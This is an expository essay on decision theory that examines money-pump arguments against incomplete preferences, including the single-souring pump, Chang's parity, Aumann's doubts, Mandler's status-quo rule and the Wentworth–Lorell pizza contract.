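# Money-Pump Arguments Against Incomplete Preferences, and the Dynamic-Choice Replies

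## Preference gaps and the idea of a money pump

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose given what she wants and believes. On its standard account, expected utility theory, a rational agent ranks her options by their average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. One of the theory's axioms about preference, completeness, requires that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. If she does neither for some pair, she has a preference gap, and her preferences are incomplete. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that incomplete preferences are irrational, by describing a series of trades in which such an agent would supposedly end up paying for something she could have kept for free.

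In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends the axioms of expected utility theory one by one with arguments of this kind. His argument for completeness relies on none of the other axioms, but completeness is a premise in his arguments for transitivity (if X is at least as desirable to an agent as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as desirable as Z) and for the two axioms that govern risky prospects. If preference gaps are rational, these later arguments lose that premise.

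### Four ways in which two options can compare

Suppose a person is choosing between two holidays, a week in the mountains (A) and a week in the city (B). The basic notion is weak preference, where A ≿ B means that she finds A at least as desirable as B. A ≿ B and B ≿ A can each hold or fail independently, which gives four possible cases.

| A ≿ B? | B ≿ A? | Relation | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
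| yes | no | strict preference for A | A ≻ B |
| no | yes | strict preference for B | B ≻ A |
| yes | yes | indifference | A ∼ B |
| no | no | preference gap | A ∥ B |

Completeness is the claim that no pair of options fits the last row. Philosophers who write about value rather than preference have a parallel notion. They usually call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good.

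Whether anything can go in the last row depends partly on what a preference is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) contrasts two conceptions. Economists who favour "revealed preference" identify preferences with choice behaviour, or with dispositions to choose. On that view the holidaymaker's preferences are automatically complete, because she must end up doing something. Most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement of comparative desirability, which explains her choice but is distinct from it. On this second conception, which the debate about gaps requires, she can book the mountains without preferring them to the city.

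Gustafsson treats a preference as a disposition to rank two options in a certain way if one were to compare them. Someone who has never thought about mountains and cities may therefore have a definite preference between them, much as a pocket calculator can add two numbers without having stored their sum. She has a preference gap only if, after comparing the two, she would rank neither at least as high as the other. This makes completeness less demanding than it may first look, because it does not require her to have already ranked every pair of options.

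### Telling a gap from indifference

Gaps and indifference are easy to confuse, since in both cases an agent prefers neither option. Gustafsson points out that merely relabelling all the indifferences of an agent who satisfies expected utility theory as gaps would not make her easier to exploit. The distinction therefore needs a practical test, and the usual one is whether a small improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it.

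A+ is the mountain week with 10 euros more, and A− is the mountain week with 10 euros less. B+ and B− are the same variations for the city. A+ is a sweetening of A, which means the same option made definitely better in one respect the agent cares about. A− is a souring of A, which means the option is made definitely worse in one such respect. Money is convenient, but the respect can be something else.

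If the holidaymaker is indifferent between A and B and her preferences are transitive, the 10 euros make her prefer A+ to B, as would any other improvement to A, however small. Suppose that A ∼ B and A+ ≻ A. Then A+ ≿ A and A ≿ B, so A+ ≿ B. If B ≿ A+ also held, then A ≿ B and B ≿ A+ would together give A ≿ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So A+ ≻ B.

A preference gap can persist when one option is slightly improved. Someone with no preference between A and B may prefer A+, which is A plus some money, to A and still have no preference between A+ and B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) gives the example of Kay, for whom neither a six-day beach holiday with her children nor a two-month course in oil painting is better than the other. A seventh day at the beach would improve the holiday slightly, but the longer holiday would still be no better for her than the course.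 If the two original options had been equally good, the extra day would have made the holiday better than the course.

A large enough improvement may still close a preference gap. Five thousand euros might well make the holidaymaker prefer the mountains. The test requires only that some sweetening or souring leave the gap in place. Gustafsson adopts this test by stipulation, so if every souring of either option, however slight, would produce a preference, he counts the pair as indifferent.

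Preference gaps, unlike indifference, are not transitive. She has a gap between A+ and B and another between B and A, but she prefers A+ to A. No single utility scale can represent this, because B would need the same value as both A+ and A, which have different values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes a model that can, in which a set of utility functions represents the agent's desires and each function assigns a number to every option. Suppose one function gives the mountains 100 and the city 60, a second gives the mountains 60 and the city 100, and 10 euros add 1 on both. She prefers one option to another when it scores at least as high on every function and higher on at least one. A+ scores 101 and 61, so she prefers it to A. It scores higher than B on the first function but lower on the second, so the gap between A+ and B remains.

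### Trees, plans and the maximality rule

Money pumps involve a sequence of choices, which decision theorists draw as a tree. The agent chooses at choice nodes, and the branches leaving each one are her options there. Some trees also have chance nodes, where an event outside her control determines which branch is followed. In the trees discussed here, she knows the whole tree from the start, and her preferences stay the same throughout.

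Suppose a travel agent first offers the holidaymaker B and, if she declines, lets her choose between A and A+. The decision tree has two choice nodes. A plan specifies a choice at every node she can reach while following it, so there are three plans: take B; decline B and then take A; decline B and then take A+. The first plan doesn't specify a choice at the second node, because she won't reach it if she takes B.

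The argument also requires a rule of choice. An agent with a preference gap between A and B cannot use the obvious rule, to pick an option at least as desirable as every other, when those are her only options, because neither meets that standard. The usual replacement is maximality, which permits an option if the agent prefers no other available option to it. If the options are A, A+ and B, maximality excludes A, because she prefers A+ to it, and permits both A+ and B. Had she been indifferent between A and B, she would have preferred A+ to both, and the rule would have permitted only A+.

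Whether maximality permits an option depends on which other options are available. It forbids her to choose A when A+ is available, but permits it when her only options are A and B. Moving through a decision tree removes options, so an agent can reach a node where maximality permits a choice that it would have excluded at the start. Money pumps against incomplete preferences rely on this.

### The money pump and the argument built on it

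A money pump is easiest to see with a different fault, cyclic preferences. Let C be a week by the sea, and suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. She holds a booking for A. An exploiter offers her C for A, then B for C, and she accepts both trades. He then offers to return A for B plus 10 euros, which would leave her with A−. If she prefers A to B by more than 10 euros' worth, she accepts this too. She now has her original booking and 10 euros less, and the exploiter can repeat the trades.

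Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes published the first example of this kind in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. The name "money pump" dates from 1965. A money pump is a practical trap, and the money-pump argument uses the mere possibility of that trap as evidence that something is wrong with the agent's preferences. In *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, Mongin (2012) divides the classic argument into two steps, from cyclic preferences to exploitability and from exploitability to irrationality, and notes that critics have disputed both.

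Some successful money pumps don't show that the victim's preferences are irrational. An exploiter who knows more than his victim can take money from almost anybody, so Gustafsson requires that the agent know in advance what decision problem she faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dynamic choice gives an example in which the agent lacks this knowledge. Alex, who has cyclic preferences over three types of computer, starts with one of them and $100, makes three trades at a dollar each, and ends up with the type of computer he started with and $97. But the offers catch him by surprise, and a defender of his preferences could blame the loss on the surprise. The entry also mentions variants of the pump that work even when the agent correctly anticipates the offers.

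Conversely, an agent can avoid being exploited without refuting the argument. Suppose the person with cyclic preferences foresees the scheme and stops preferring the sea to the mountains. She keeps her money, but she does so by giving up the pattern of preference that the argument was meant to discredit, so Gustafsson counts this as a victory for the argument. He also does not think it matters that few people ever meet such an exploiter. His argument assumes that whether someone's preferences are rational should not depend on the situation they happen to be in, so one possible situation where those preferences would force an irrational choice is enough to show that they are irrational. The size of the loss does not matter to him either, even if she pays only one cent for something she could have kept for free.

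In a forcing money pump, rationality requires the agent to take every step towards the loss. In a non-forcing pump, it permits every step but does not require all of them. The cyclic pump is forcing for someone who judges each offer separately, because she strictly prefers what the exploiter offers at every stage. But the holidaymaker has a preference gap between A− and B, so she may choose either. The simplest pump against gaps, in which she gives up A with the prospect of getting B and then chooses A−, is therefore non-forcing. She may choose B instead, in which case the exploiter has only swapped one holiday for another.

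### Four ways of choosing over time

Whether a pump works also depends on how the agent treats her future choices. The literature distinguishes four approaches, which the cyclic pump can illustrate.

A myopic agent judges each offer as if it were the last. She makes all three trades because each time she prefers what she gets to what she gives up.

Under naive choice, an agent picks afresh among the acceptable plans at each node, without predicting whether it will depart from the plan it picks. It might set out to finish with B and then, when the last offer arrives, pick the plan that leads to A−.

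A sophisticated agent uses backward induction. She predicts her later choices, starting from the last node and working backwards, and chooses now based on those predictions. She foresees that if she had B, she would go on to choose A−. Since she prefers C to A−, she trades A for C and stops there.

Resolute choice means adopting a plan and carrying it out because one has adopted it. A resolute agent could decide at the start to refuse every offer, and would then keep A even when she would otherwise have traded it for C.

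Foresight protects the sophisticated agent from this series of offers, but she can still be exploited by a different one. In Gustafsson's Upfront Money Pump, she starts with A, and the exploiter first offers her A−. If she refuses, he offers B, and if she refuses that, he offers C. At the last node, she would take C over A. Refusing B at the second node would therefore leave her with C, so she would take B. Since refusing A− at the first node would lead her to B, she takes A−, although she could have kept A without paying by refusing all three offers.

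Every step of that reasoning uses a strict preference to predict what she would do next. Where she has a gap, her choice cannot be predicted from her preferences alone, and it is not obvious how she should reason about a node at which she might choose either option. The result for cycles therefore does not simply carry over to incomplete preferences, and both of the steps that Mongin distinguishes have to be argued again for gaps. The first is whether preference gaps expose an agent who knows what offers are coming to a sure loss. The second is whether, if they do, that makes the gaps irrational or the fault lies in the way she chooses.

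## The case that preference gaps are rational

Defenders of preference gaps hold that a person can compare two options carefully, make no mistake, and still rank neither at least as high as the other. They usually argue from choices between very different goods, such as two careers.

### The small-improvement argument

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz described a person who could have a successful career either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Suppose she knows what both lives would be like and prefers neither. The law firm then adds 500 euros a year to its offer. She would rather be a lawyer with the extra money than without it, but the money does not make her prefer the law to the clarinet. If Law+ is the law career with the extra 500 euros, the argument goes like this:

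1. She does not prefer Law to Clarinet, and she does not prefer Clarinet to Law.
2. She prefers Law+ to Law.
3. She does not prefer Law+ to Clarinet.
4. If she preferred Law+ to Law and were indifferent between Law and Clarinet, she would prefer Law+ to Clarinet.
5. So she is not indifferent between Law and Clarinet (from 2, 3 and 4).
6. So she has a preference gap between Law and Clarinet (from 1 and 5).

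The argument counts against completeness as a requirement of rationality only if premises 1 to 3 describe someone who could be rational. Premise 4, PI-transitivity, is a principle about how rational preferences fit together (P stands for strict preference and I for indifference). Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens prove in *Small amendment arguments* (2024) that, given premises 1 to 3, the gap between Law and Clarinet follows if and only if her preferences among the three careers satisfy PI-transitivity. They credit Gustafsson and Espinoza (2010) with identifying PI-transitivity as a core premise.

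Someone who rejects premise 4 can describe the same person without a preference gap. She is indifferent between Law and Clarinet, indifferent between Law+ and Clarinet, and prefers Law+ to Law. These preferences are complete and contain no cycle of strict preferences, but they are not transitive. Van Hees and colleagues point out that premises 1 to 3 alone cannot rule out such a description.

Indifference can fail to be transitive when differences are too small to notice. Gustafsson gives the example of someone who cannot taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in her coffee, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. This explanation fits the career case less well, because the person choosing a career notices the 500 euros and wants them. A critic would have to say that the money matters to her when she compares the two law careers but not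 when she compares either with the clarinet career.

Defenders of expected utility theory cannot take this way out, because the theory requires transitivity as well as completeness. They must either deny premise 1 or 3, or accept the description and call the person irrational, which is what the money-pump argument tries to establish. Gustafsson (2016) argues in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* that the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rationality permits gaps. If he is right, supporters of gaps cannot use that argument to support premise 4, and must rely on the premise's own plausibility.

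### Incomparable, or on a par

Raz wrote about value rather than preference. He treated the pattern in the career case as a mark of incommensurability: neither option is better than the other, and some third option is or could be better than one of them without being better than the other. On his view, the options cannot be ranked against each other, but the person still has reasons to act on. She can justifiably choose either career because neither is worse than the other, which is the maximality rule's counterpart for value.

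Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, accepts the pattern but thinks that the options are comparable. Most philosophers had assumed that if two items are comparable, one is better or they are equally good. Chang argues for a fourth relation, being "on a par". She uses the small-improvement argument to argue that none of the three usual relations holds, and what she calls the chaining argument to argue that the items are comparable nonetheless.

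In the career example, the argument starts with a law career so dismal that the clarinet career is plainly better, which makes the two comparable. The law career then improves in tiny steps, each in a single respect, until it is the successful career of the original example. Chang argues that no step so small could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. The successful law career is therefore comparable with the clarinet career, and since it is neither better, worse, nor equally good, some fourth relation must hold.

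One motive for parity is the worry that a person cannot rationally justify a choice between options she cannot compare. If Law and Clarinet are on a par, she can base her choice on that comparison. But whether Raz or Chang is right makes no difference to completeness. Parity would describe a preference gap more informatively, but someone whose preferences had the structure Chang describes would still find neither career at least as desirable as the other, which completeness rules out.

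### Aumann's doubt

The economist Robert Aumann objected to completeness on more general grounds, calling it "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory (quoted in Lederman 2023, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*). He thought the other axioms also misdescribe real people, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for how people ought to be.

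In Aumann's example, someone may prefer a cup of cocoa to a lottery with a 75 per cent chance of coffee and a 25 per cent chance of tea, but have the opposite preference when the chances are reversed. If completeness holds, then at every mixture in between they must prefer the lottery, prefer the cocoa, or be indifferent. Aumann doubted that rationality requires them to fix a break-even point. As Gustafsson describes the case, there would instead be a range of probabilities over which they have a preference gap between the lottery and the cocoa. Within that range, slightly lowering the chance of coffee is a small improvement to the lottery, and it leaves the gap in place just as the 500 euros do.

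Utility theory does not need completeness merely to have utilities. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, showed that a theory parallel to the standard one survives without it. His utility function is weaker than the standard one. It gives X a higher number than Y whenever the agent prefers X to Y, but a higher number no longer implies a preference. The holidaymaker's week in the mountains might score 1, the week in the city 1.5, and the mountains with 10 euros more 2. The numbers correctly rank the mountains with the extra money above the mountains alone, but the city's place between them has no meaning, and other numbers would do as well. A set of utility functions loses less information, and Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, show that the set representing an agent's preferences is unique in a well-defined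 sense. Combining gaps with the remaining axioms for lotteries still creates problems of its own, as Lederman argues.

History also gives us a reason to ask why anyone accepted the completeness axiom. Mandler notes in *Economics without Preferences* that nineteenth-century economists pictured people as weighing amounts of pleasure. If every good delivers some quantity of the same thing, any two goods are comparable, and completeness needs no further defence. Economists later gave up that psychology but kept the axiom, and Mandler complains that they never replaced the justification. This doesn't show that completeness is false, but it does mean that anyone who calls it a requirement of rationality has to supply an argument, and the money pump is the main candidate.

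### Several rankings at once

A gap can look like a mere absence, as if the agent had stopped thinking too early. Its defenders have a more positive picture, in which she has several complete rankings and has not settled on one of them. Włodek Rabinowicz uses this picture, and Gustafsson reports an example of his with two rankings. In terms of the holidays they are:

- Ranking 1: B ≻ A ≻ A−
- Ranking 2: A ≻ A− ≻ B

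Ranking 1 might be how the holidaymaker ranks the holidays when she thinks about museums and friends, and Ranking 2 how she ranks them when she thinks about quiet and fresh air. She prefers one holiday to another only when both rankings put it higher. Both put A above A−, so she prefers A to A−. But they order A and B differently, and souring A by 10 euros doesn't change that, so she has a gap between A and B and also between A− and B.

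The picture also supplies the transitivity that the small-improvement argument needs. If each ranking is transitive, whatever they agree on is transitive too. When she is indifferent between two options, both rankings place them level, so if both place a third option above one of them, they also place it above the other. PI-transitivity therefore holds, and someone who finds the picture attractive has a reason to accept premise 4.

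It also suggests why a preference gap need not be a failure of reason. Neither ranking is mistaken, and the holidaymaker may see reasons for both. Completeness would require her to adopt one of them or decide how much quiet is worth how much company, and she may have no standard that favours one answer over another. Mandler describes such agents as being "of several minds" about a trade-off, and thinks they may reasonably refuse to give up what they have unless all their conflicting attitudes favour the exchange.

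Designers of decision-support methods sometimes build in preference gaps on purpose. Cailloux and Destercke (2017), in *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, give a simplified example with three criteria. One option ranks at least as high as another if it does at least as well on two of the three, unless it falls short by 2 or more on some criterion, which acts as a veto. If one option scores 0, 0 and 2, and another scores 1, 1 and 0, the first does better on only one criterion, while the second does better on two but is vetoed for falling short by 2 on the third. Neither ranks at least as high as the other, even though the method and all the scores are fully specified.

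### Ignorance and indeterminacy

The same set of rankings can also be interpreted as guesses at the single complete preference that the agent already has. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods in which an analyst who knows a few of a client's preferences considers every ranking consistent with them and draws only the conclusions on which all those rankings agree. Where the rankings disagree, the gap is in the analyst's information. An agent can also lack information about her own preferences. Blume, Easley and Halpern (2018) suggest in *Constructive Decision Theory* that a set of utilities can represent someone's lack of confidence about her own tastes, perhaps because she has not had time to think them through.

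On this reading, the person prefers either Law or Clarinet but doesn't know which, so premise 1 of the small-improvement argument may be false. Her ignorance also explains why the extra 500 euros change nothing. If she suspects she favours one career by a wide margin but can't tell which, a small raise leaves her almost as unsure as before. Insensitivity to sweetening therefore distinguishes a preference gap from indifference, but not from ignorance of one's own preference.

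If the ignorance reading is right, there should be an exact salary at which her preference changes direction, whether or not she can identify it. More experience or reflection should tend to reveal her preference, and she would have a reason to pay for a trial month in each profession. The reading fits best when she knows little about the two lives. It is less convincing about someone who has practised both professions for years and still ranks neither above the other. It is also hard to reconcile with Gustafsson's own account of preference as a disposition to rank options when one compares them. On that account, if she has compared the careers properly and produced no ranking, she has no hidden preference to discover. A defender of the ignorance reading could answer that her comparison was not good enough, or that she doesn't know which career would be better for her. The second kind of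 ignorance is ordinary, but it concerns value rather than preference.

According to the indeterminacy reading, it is indeterminate which complete preference she has, much as it can be indeterminate whether a man with thinning hair is bald, so there is no hidden fact for her to find out. Each ranking is complete and is an acceptable way of making her vague preference precise. It is therefore true that she prefers Law, or prefers Clarinet, or is indifferent, although none of the three is true by itself. Premises 1 and 3 are then neither true nor false, so the small-improvement argument cannot rely on them. Nicolas Espinoza has argued that the mere possibility of such indeterminacy defeats the argument.

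John Broome defends the view that it can be indeterminate which of two things is better. Suppose the law salary rises slowly from almost nothing to a fortune. Clarinet is clearly better at the bottom and Law is clearly better at the top, but in between is a zone where it is hard to say, and the edges of that zone seem blurred. Broome argues that a zone of real incomparability could not have blurred edges. His argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle, which implies that if it is false that Clarinet is better than Law, but not false that Law is better than Clarinet, then Law is better than Clarinet.

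At a salary on the blurred upper edge of the supposed zone, Clarinet is definitely not better than Law, and it is unsettled whether Law is better than Clarinet. The collapsing principle implies that Law is better, which contradicts the assumption that this is unsettled. So either the edge is sharp or there is no zone of incomparability. Broome finds a sharp edge hard to believe and concludes that the whole zone is one of vagueness. Critics have offered counterexamples to the principle, and someone who rejects it can accept gaps with blurred edges.

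Chang's chaining argument moves by tiny steps, as the ancient paradox of the heap does, so one might suspect that it relies on vagueness. In a later paper on whether hard cases are vague cases, Chang grants that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, and that she needs a separate argument to rule it out. That argument appeals to what is left unresolved after an arbitrary decision. If people had to sort men into bald and not bald, they could settle a borderline case by stipulation, and no substantive question would remain. But if someone stipulated that the law career was better, how the two careers really compare would still be an open question. This seems right about careers, but a believer in indeterminacy could reply that it shows only how much more is at stake in choosing a career than in classifying hair.

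People's verdicts about such cases therefore cannot show which reading is right, since every reading, including the complete but non-transitive one, allows someone to say that she prefers neither career and that a small raise does not help. Data about choices help somewhat. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment in which subjects could select several alternatives from a menu, and some could also decline to choose. It compared each subject's decisions with three models of stable preferences that allow for indifference, incompleteness or both. One of the three models explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of subjects well. However, Cajueiro and Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, show that without completeness, checking whether choices fit such a model becomes computationally hard and may even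 require infinitely many observations.

Cailloux and Destercke also mention a proposal by Danan and Ziegelmeyer to count two options as incomparable when someone will pay a small price to postpone choosing between them. A person who thinks she has an undiscovered preference would pay for the delay too, so the test does not distinguish incomparability from ignorance of one's own preference.

Other experiments show that people's comparisons depend on how the question is asked. Cailloux and Destercke describe one about a polluted beach, where a full clean-up would cost $750,000 a year and a partial one $250,000. When 104 subjects chose between the two, 48 per cent took the full clean-up. Another 170 subjects stated what one programme would have to cost to be as good as the other, and only 12 per cent gave answers that implied a preference for the full clean-up. Cailloux and Destercke conclude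 that people often lack a clear preference between such options. This is evidence that actual preferences are incomplete, at least if a preference must be stable under irrelevant changes. It is much weaker evidence that rationality permits gaps, since a defender of completeness can call the shift between the two methods an error.

Whether apparent gaps are indeterminate preferences or real gaps matters for the rest of the theory. Gustafsson (2016) argues that the money-pump argument for transitivity works if preferences may be indeterminate but must be complete. Someone who wants to keep that argument therefore has a reason to prefer the indeterminacy reading.

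### How many comparisons completeness asks for

Aumann also objected that some choices are so hypothetical that a person will never face them, and others are too complicated for her to have any honest view about. The problem is worse in the models of modern economics. Mandler calls their demands "herculean" because an agent must be able to compare detailed plans for a lifetime of consumption, with a separate provision for every way the world might turn out. Blume and colleagues similarly do not require completeness, because the set of possible acts is enormous and may include many that the agent will never consider.

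Gustafsson's dispositional account, with its comparison to a pocket calculator, answers the objection about numbers. He adds that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who founded modern expected utility theory, required only such a disposition. Their agent must be able to say which of two alternatives he prefers when presented with them.

This reply convincingly answers the complaint that nobody could make so many comparisons, but it doesn't address the careers example, where the person has only one comparison to make and has made it. A calculator returns an answer for every pair of numbers because every pair has a sum, but the dispute is about whether every comparison of two lives has an answer. Mandler says explicitly that incompleteness need not come from complexity or a lack of information.

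### Preference as judgement and preference as choice

All of these arguments treat preferences as judgements. Lederman, citing earlier work by Mandler, calls such preferences *psychological* and regards them as naturally incomplete, unlike the *revealed* preferences that economists infer from choices. Revealed preferences are trivially complete, since an agent who must take one of two options will take one. Completeness in that sense needs no money-pump defence, and it doesn't imply that a person can compare a law career with a musical one.

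Inferring preferences from choices can make a preference gap look like a failure of transitivity. Suppose that the holidaymaker keeps her current booking unless she definitely prefers the one she is offered. She keeps A when offered B, and keeps B when offered A+. An observer would record that A is at least as good for her as B, and B at least as good as A+. But when she holds A and is offered A+, she switches. The recorded preferences are therefore complete but not transitive, although her judgements were transitive all along and none of her choices left her worse off.

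Mandler (2025) argues in *The Rationality of Choice* that an agent's preferences can be incomplete if her judgements about her own welfare define them, and that sequences of her choices can be intransitive if those choices define her preferences. An argument that rational preferences are both complete and transitive therefore has to use "preference" in one sense throughout.

The distinction also suggests a different explanation for some well-known findings in behavioural economics. People tend to demand more money to give up a thing than they would have paid to get it, and many economists explain this by saying that preferences change with what a person owns. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, objects that this account makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves the person better or worse off. He proposes instead that preferences are incomplete but stay the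 same. *Choices without preferences* (2025) develops a similar idea in psychology. It separates how a person evaluates options from the policy she uses to choose when her evaluation doesn't settle the matter, and it explains people's attachment to what they already have by a cautious policy rather than a special dislike of losses.

If this is right, some behaviour that looks irrational is a sensible way of handling preference gaps. Mandler claims that agents can protect themselves from harm by keeping what they have unless they are offered something unambiguously better. The holidaymaker who follows this rule would never trade A for B. Maximality, by contrast, allows her to trade A for B and then B for A−.

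## Traders who look only at the offer in front of them

In the simplest money pump against preference gaps, a trader swaps A for B and then B for A−. It works best on a myopic trader. Gustafsson calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump and credits it to Ruth Chang, who described it in 1997.

### The single-souring pump

The holidaymaker has booked A, the week in the mountains, and a travel agent offers to exchange it for B, the week in the city. If she refuses, she keeps A and the offers end. If she accepts, the agent then offers to exchange B for A for a fee of 10 euros. Accepting this second offer leaves her with A−, and refusing it leaves her with B. She knows all this in advance, but a myopic trader makes no use of it.

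When the travel agent offers her B, she compares it with A and prefers neither, so accepting does not go against her preferences. The same is true when he offers her A− and she compares it with B. If she accepts both offers, she has paid 10 euros to get back a booking she already had, and she prefers the A she started with to the A− she now holds.

Her preferences don't determine whether this happens. Suppose she flips a fair coin whenever she faces a gap. She then keeps A half the time, stops at B a quarter of the time, and ends with A− a quarter of the time. She pays 10 euros in one round out of four, or 2.50 euros a round on average. That figure counts only the money she hands over, not how much better or worse her holidays are, because her preferences supply no exchange rate between the mountains and the city.

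The travel agent cannot count on a profit either, because she may stop at B. Gustafsson therefore considers non-forcing pumps implausible as ways to exploit people. Suppose B is worth d euros more to the travel agent than A. He gains 10 euros in a quarter of the rounds and loses d euros in another quarter, so his average profit is (10 − d)/4 euros a round. If he could have sold the city week (B) for 50 euros more than the mountain week (A), he loses an average of 10 euros a round.

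His prospects improve if he can keep making offers to someone who keeps flipping coins. Whenever she stops at B, he can run the pump in reverse, offering her A for B and then B back for 10 euros. The exchanges between mountains and city cancel out, so he is never more than one exchange away from where he began, and the fees accumulate. After 100 rounds he can expect about 250 euros. The uncertainty of his profit is therefore a weak defence for a habitual coin-flipper. A better defence is that a preference gap doesn't require her to flip coins, and she could settle every gap by keeping what she has.

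### Trading only for something better

A trader who follows that policy swaps only when she strictly prefers the new option to the one she holds. Mandler recommends this cautious rule, and John Wentworth once defended it in a different setting. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, recall Wentworth's earlier argument that an agent can refuse to trade between two pizza toppings in either direction without being exploitable. He modelled such an agent as a committee of "subagents", each with its own utility function and a veto over every trade. As before, the agent has several complete rankings, but now it keeps what it has unless they all favour a change.

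The rule stops the single-souring pump because the holidaymaker refuses B. More generally, she trades only for something she prefers to what she holds. If her strict preferences are transitive, she must therefore finish with either her original holding or something she prefers to it, so no series of offers can leave her with a soured version of it.

But suppose the travel agent offers a bonus instead of charging a fee, which is the single-sweetening case. He offers B for A as before and, if she accepts, offers A+ for B. By accepting both offers, she could finish with the mountain week and 10 euros more. Under the cautious rule she refuses B, keeps A, and forgoes a sure gain. Even if she already held B, she would refuse A+, because she also has a gap between B and A+.

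| What she does at a gap | Offers of B, then A− | Offers of B, then A+ |
|---|---|---|
| Flips a fair coin | Pays 10 euros a quarter of the time | Gains 10 euros a quarter of the time |
| Keeps what she has | Ends with A | Ends with A and misses A+ |
| Takes what is on offer | Ends with A− | Ends with A+ |

None of these policies is sure to do well in both cases. She could do well in both by swapping A for B and then accepting A+ but refusing A−. She would then end up with B in the souring case, which is not a sure loss, and with A+ in the sweetening case. But the travel agent can also start her off with B and offer her A, followed by either B− or B+. To do well in those cases too, she must also swap B for A, accept B+ and refuse B−.

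These are exactly the trades of someone indifferent between A and B, who exchanges them freely in both directions but lets 10 euros either way decide. So if the holidaymaker judges each swap only by what she holds and what is on offer, she must trade as if she had no gap to be sure of avoiding both the fee and the missed bonus in all four cases. She may still judge that neither holiday is at least as desirable as the other, but no one could tell that from her trades in these cases.

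### The pizza contract

Wentworth came to think that his earlier view was wrong. Wentworth and Lorell argue that agents with incomplete preferences have an incentive to complete them, and illustrate this with two people, John and David, who must choose a pizza together. John and David assign these utilities to the toppings:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
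| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

John and David get three chances to trade their current pizza for a randomly chosen one, and they trade only if both prefer the new pizza. John would veto a trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David would veto a trade from anchovy to pepperoni, yet both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. Their joint preferences over mushroom, anchovy and pepperoni have the same structure as the preferences over A, B and A+.

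Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on trading mushroom for anchovy and David gives up his on trading anchovy for pepperoni. The pair would then rank all five toppings, from best to worst: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese. But if the chance to trade anchovy for pepperoni comes up much more often than the chance to trade mushroom for anchovy, David would lose by signing, since he likes anchovy best of the three disputed toppings.

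Wentworth and Lorell's solution is to randomise the contract. In a simplified version with invented numbers, John and David start with mushroom 20 per cent of the time and receive a single offer, of anchovy. The rest of the time they start with anchovy and receive a single offer, of pepperoni. With both vetoes they never trade, so John's average utility is 1.2 and David's is 2.6. If both give up their vetoes, John's average rises to 2.6 but David's falls to 2.2.

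Suppose that John gives up his veto for certain, while David gives his up with a probability of one quarter. They still end up with anchovy 80 per cent of the time, but the other 20 per cent is now pepperoni instead of mushroom. John's average is 1.4 and David's is 2.8, so both gain. The general method is to choose the two probabilities so that the chance of anchovy stays the same. The contract then only moves probability from mushroom to pepperoni, which both of them want.

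Wentworth and Lorell claim that such an improvement is available whenever preferences are "strongly incomplete", meaning that the agent prefers one option to another but has no preference between a third option and either of them. A, A+ and B meet this condition, as do the options in any gap that survives a sweetening. If no three options meet it, they argue, a utility function can represent the preferences. The options then fall into groups. The agent has no preference between options in the same group and prefers everything in one group to everything in the next, so a single number can represent each group. They conclude that strongly incomplete preferences are unstable, because an agent who has them gains by committing itself to more complete ones.

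Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument rather than a rigorous proof, and it depends on the offers the agent expects. The contract brings no gain if the relevant offers never come, and John and David may fail to find probabilities that suit them both if they disagree about which offers are likely. Wentworth and Lorell also point out an "inconsistent myopia" in their set-up, since John and David consider future offers when they write the contract but ignore them when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell reply that the far-sighted party can be someone or something other than the traders, such as a designer who fixes a myopic trader's preferences in advance, or natural selection.

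The philosopher Elliott Thornley replied that Wentworth and Lorell test only one way of acting on incomplete preferences, a myopic rule that gives each ranking a veto. A trader who considers the whole series of offers can see that accepting B leads to A+, and she can take B for that reason, without a contract or a change in her preferences. Wentworth answered that real traders often don't know which offers will come, so a rule that works on a small decision tree may be of little use to them. Thornley responded that such a trader can treat an uncertain series of offers as a lottery over its possible results and choose between lotteries.

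The exchange limits what the pizza example can show. A trader who can plan has ways of getting A+ without closing the gap in her preferences. Completing her preferences may help a trader who can't plan, but she wouldn't see the benefit herself. A designer might have good reason to build a myopic trader with complete preferences, but that reason depends on the trader's limited abilities and doesn't show that someone who reasons well must close her gaps.

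### Peterson's case for accepting B

Martin Peterson (2007), in *Parity, Clumpiness and Rational Choice*, argues that options on a par, in Chang's sense, expose an agent to the single-souring pump. He makes no claim about how often the agent will lose. His central premise is that value guides choice. If one option is more valuable than another, the agent must not choose the less valuable one. If they are equally valuable, she may choose either. Peterson holds that she may also choose either when they are on a par.

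Suppose that A and B are on a par, and that B and A− are too. By Peterson's premise, the holidaymaker may choose B over A, and may then choose A− over B. Both trades are permissible, yet she ends up with A−, a worse holiday than A. Someone who wants to keep parity would have to say which choice was wrong, but parity seems to permit both.

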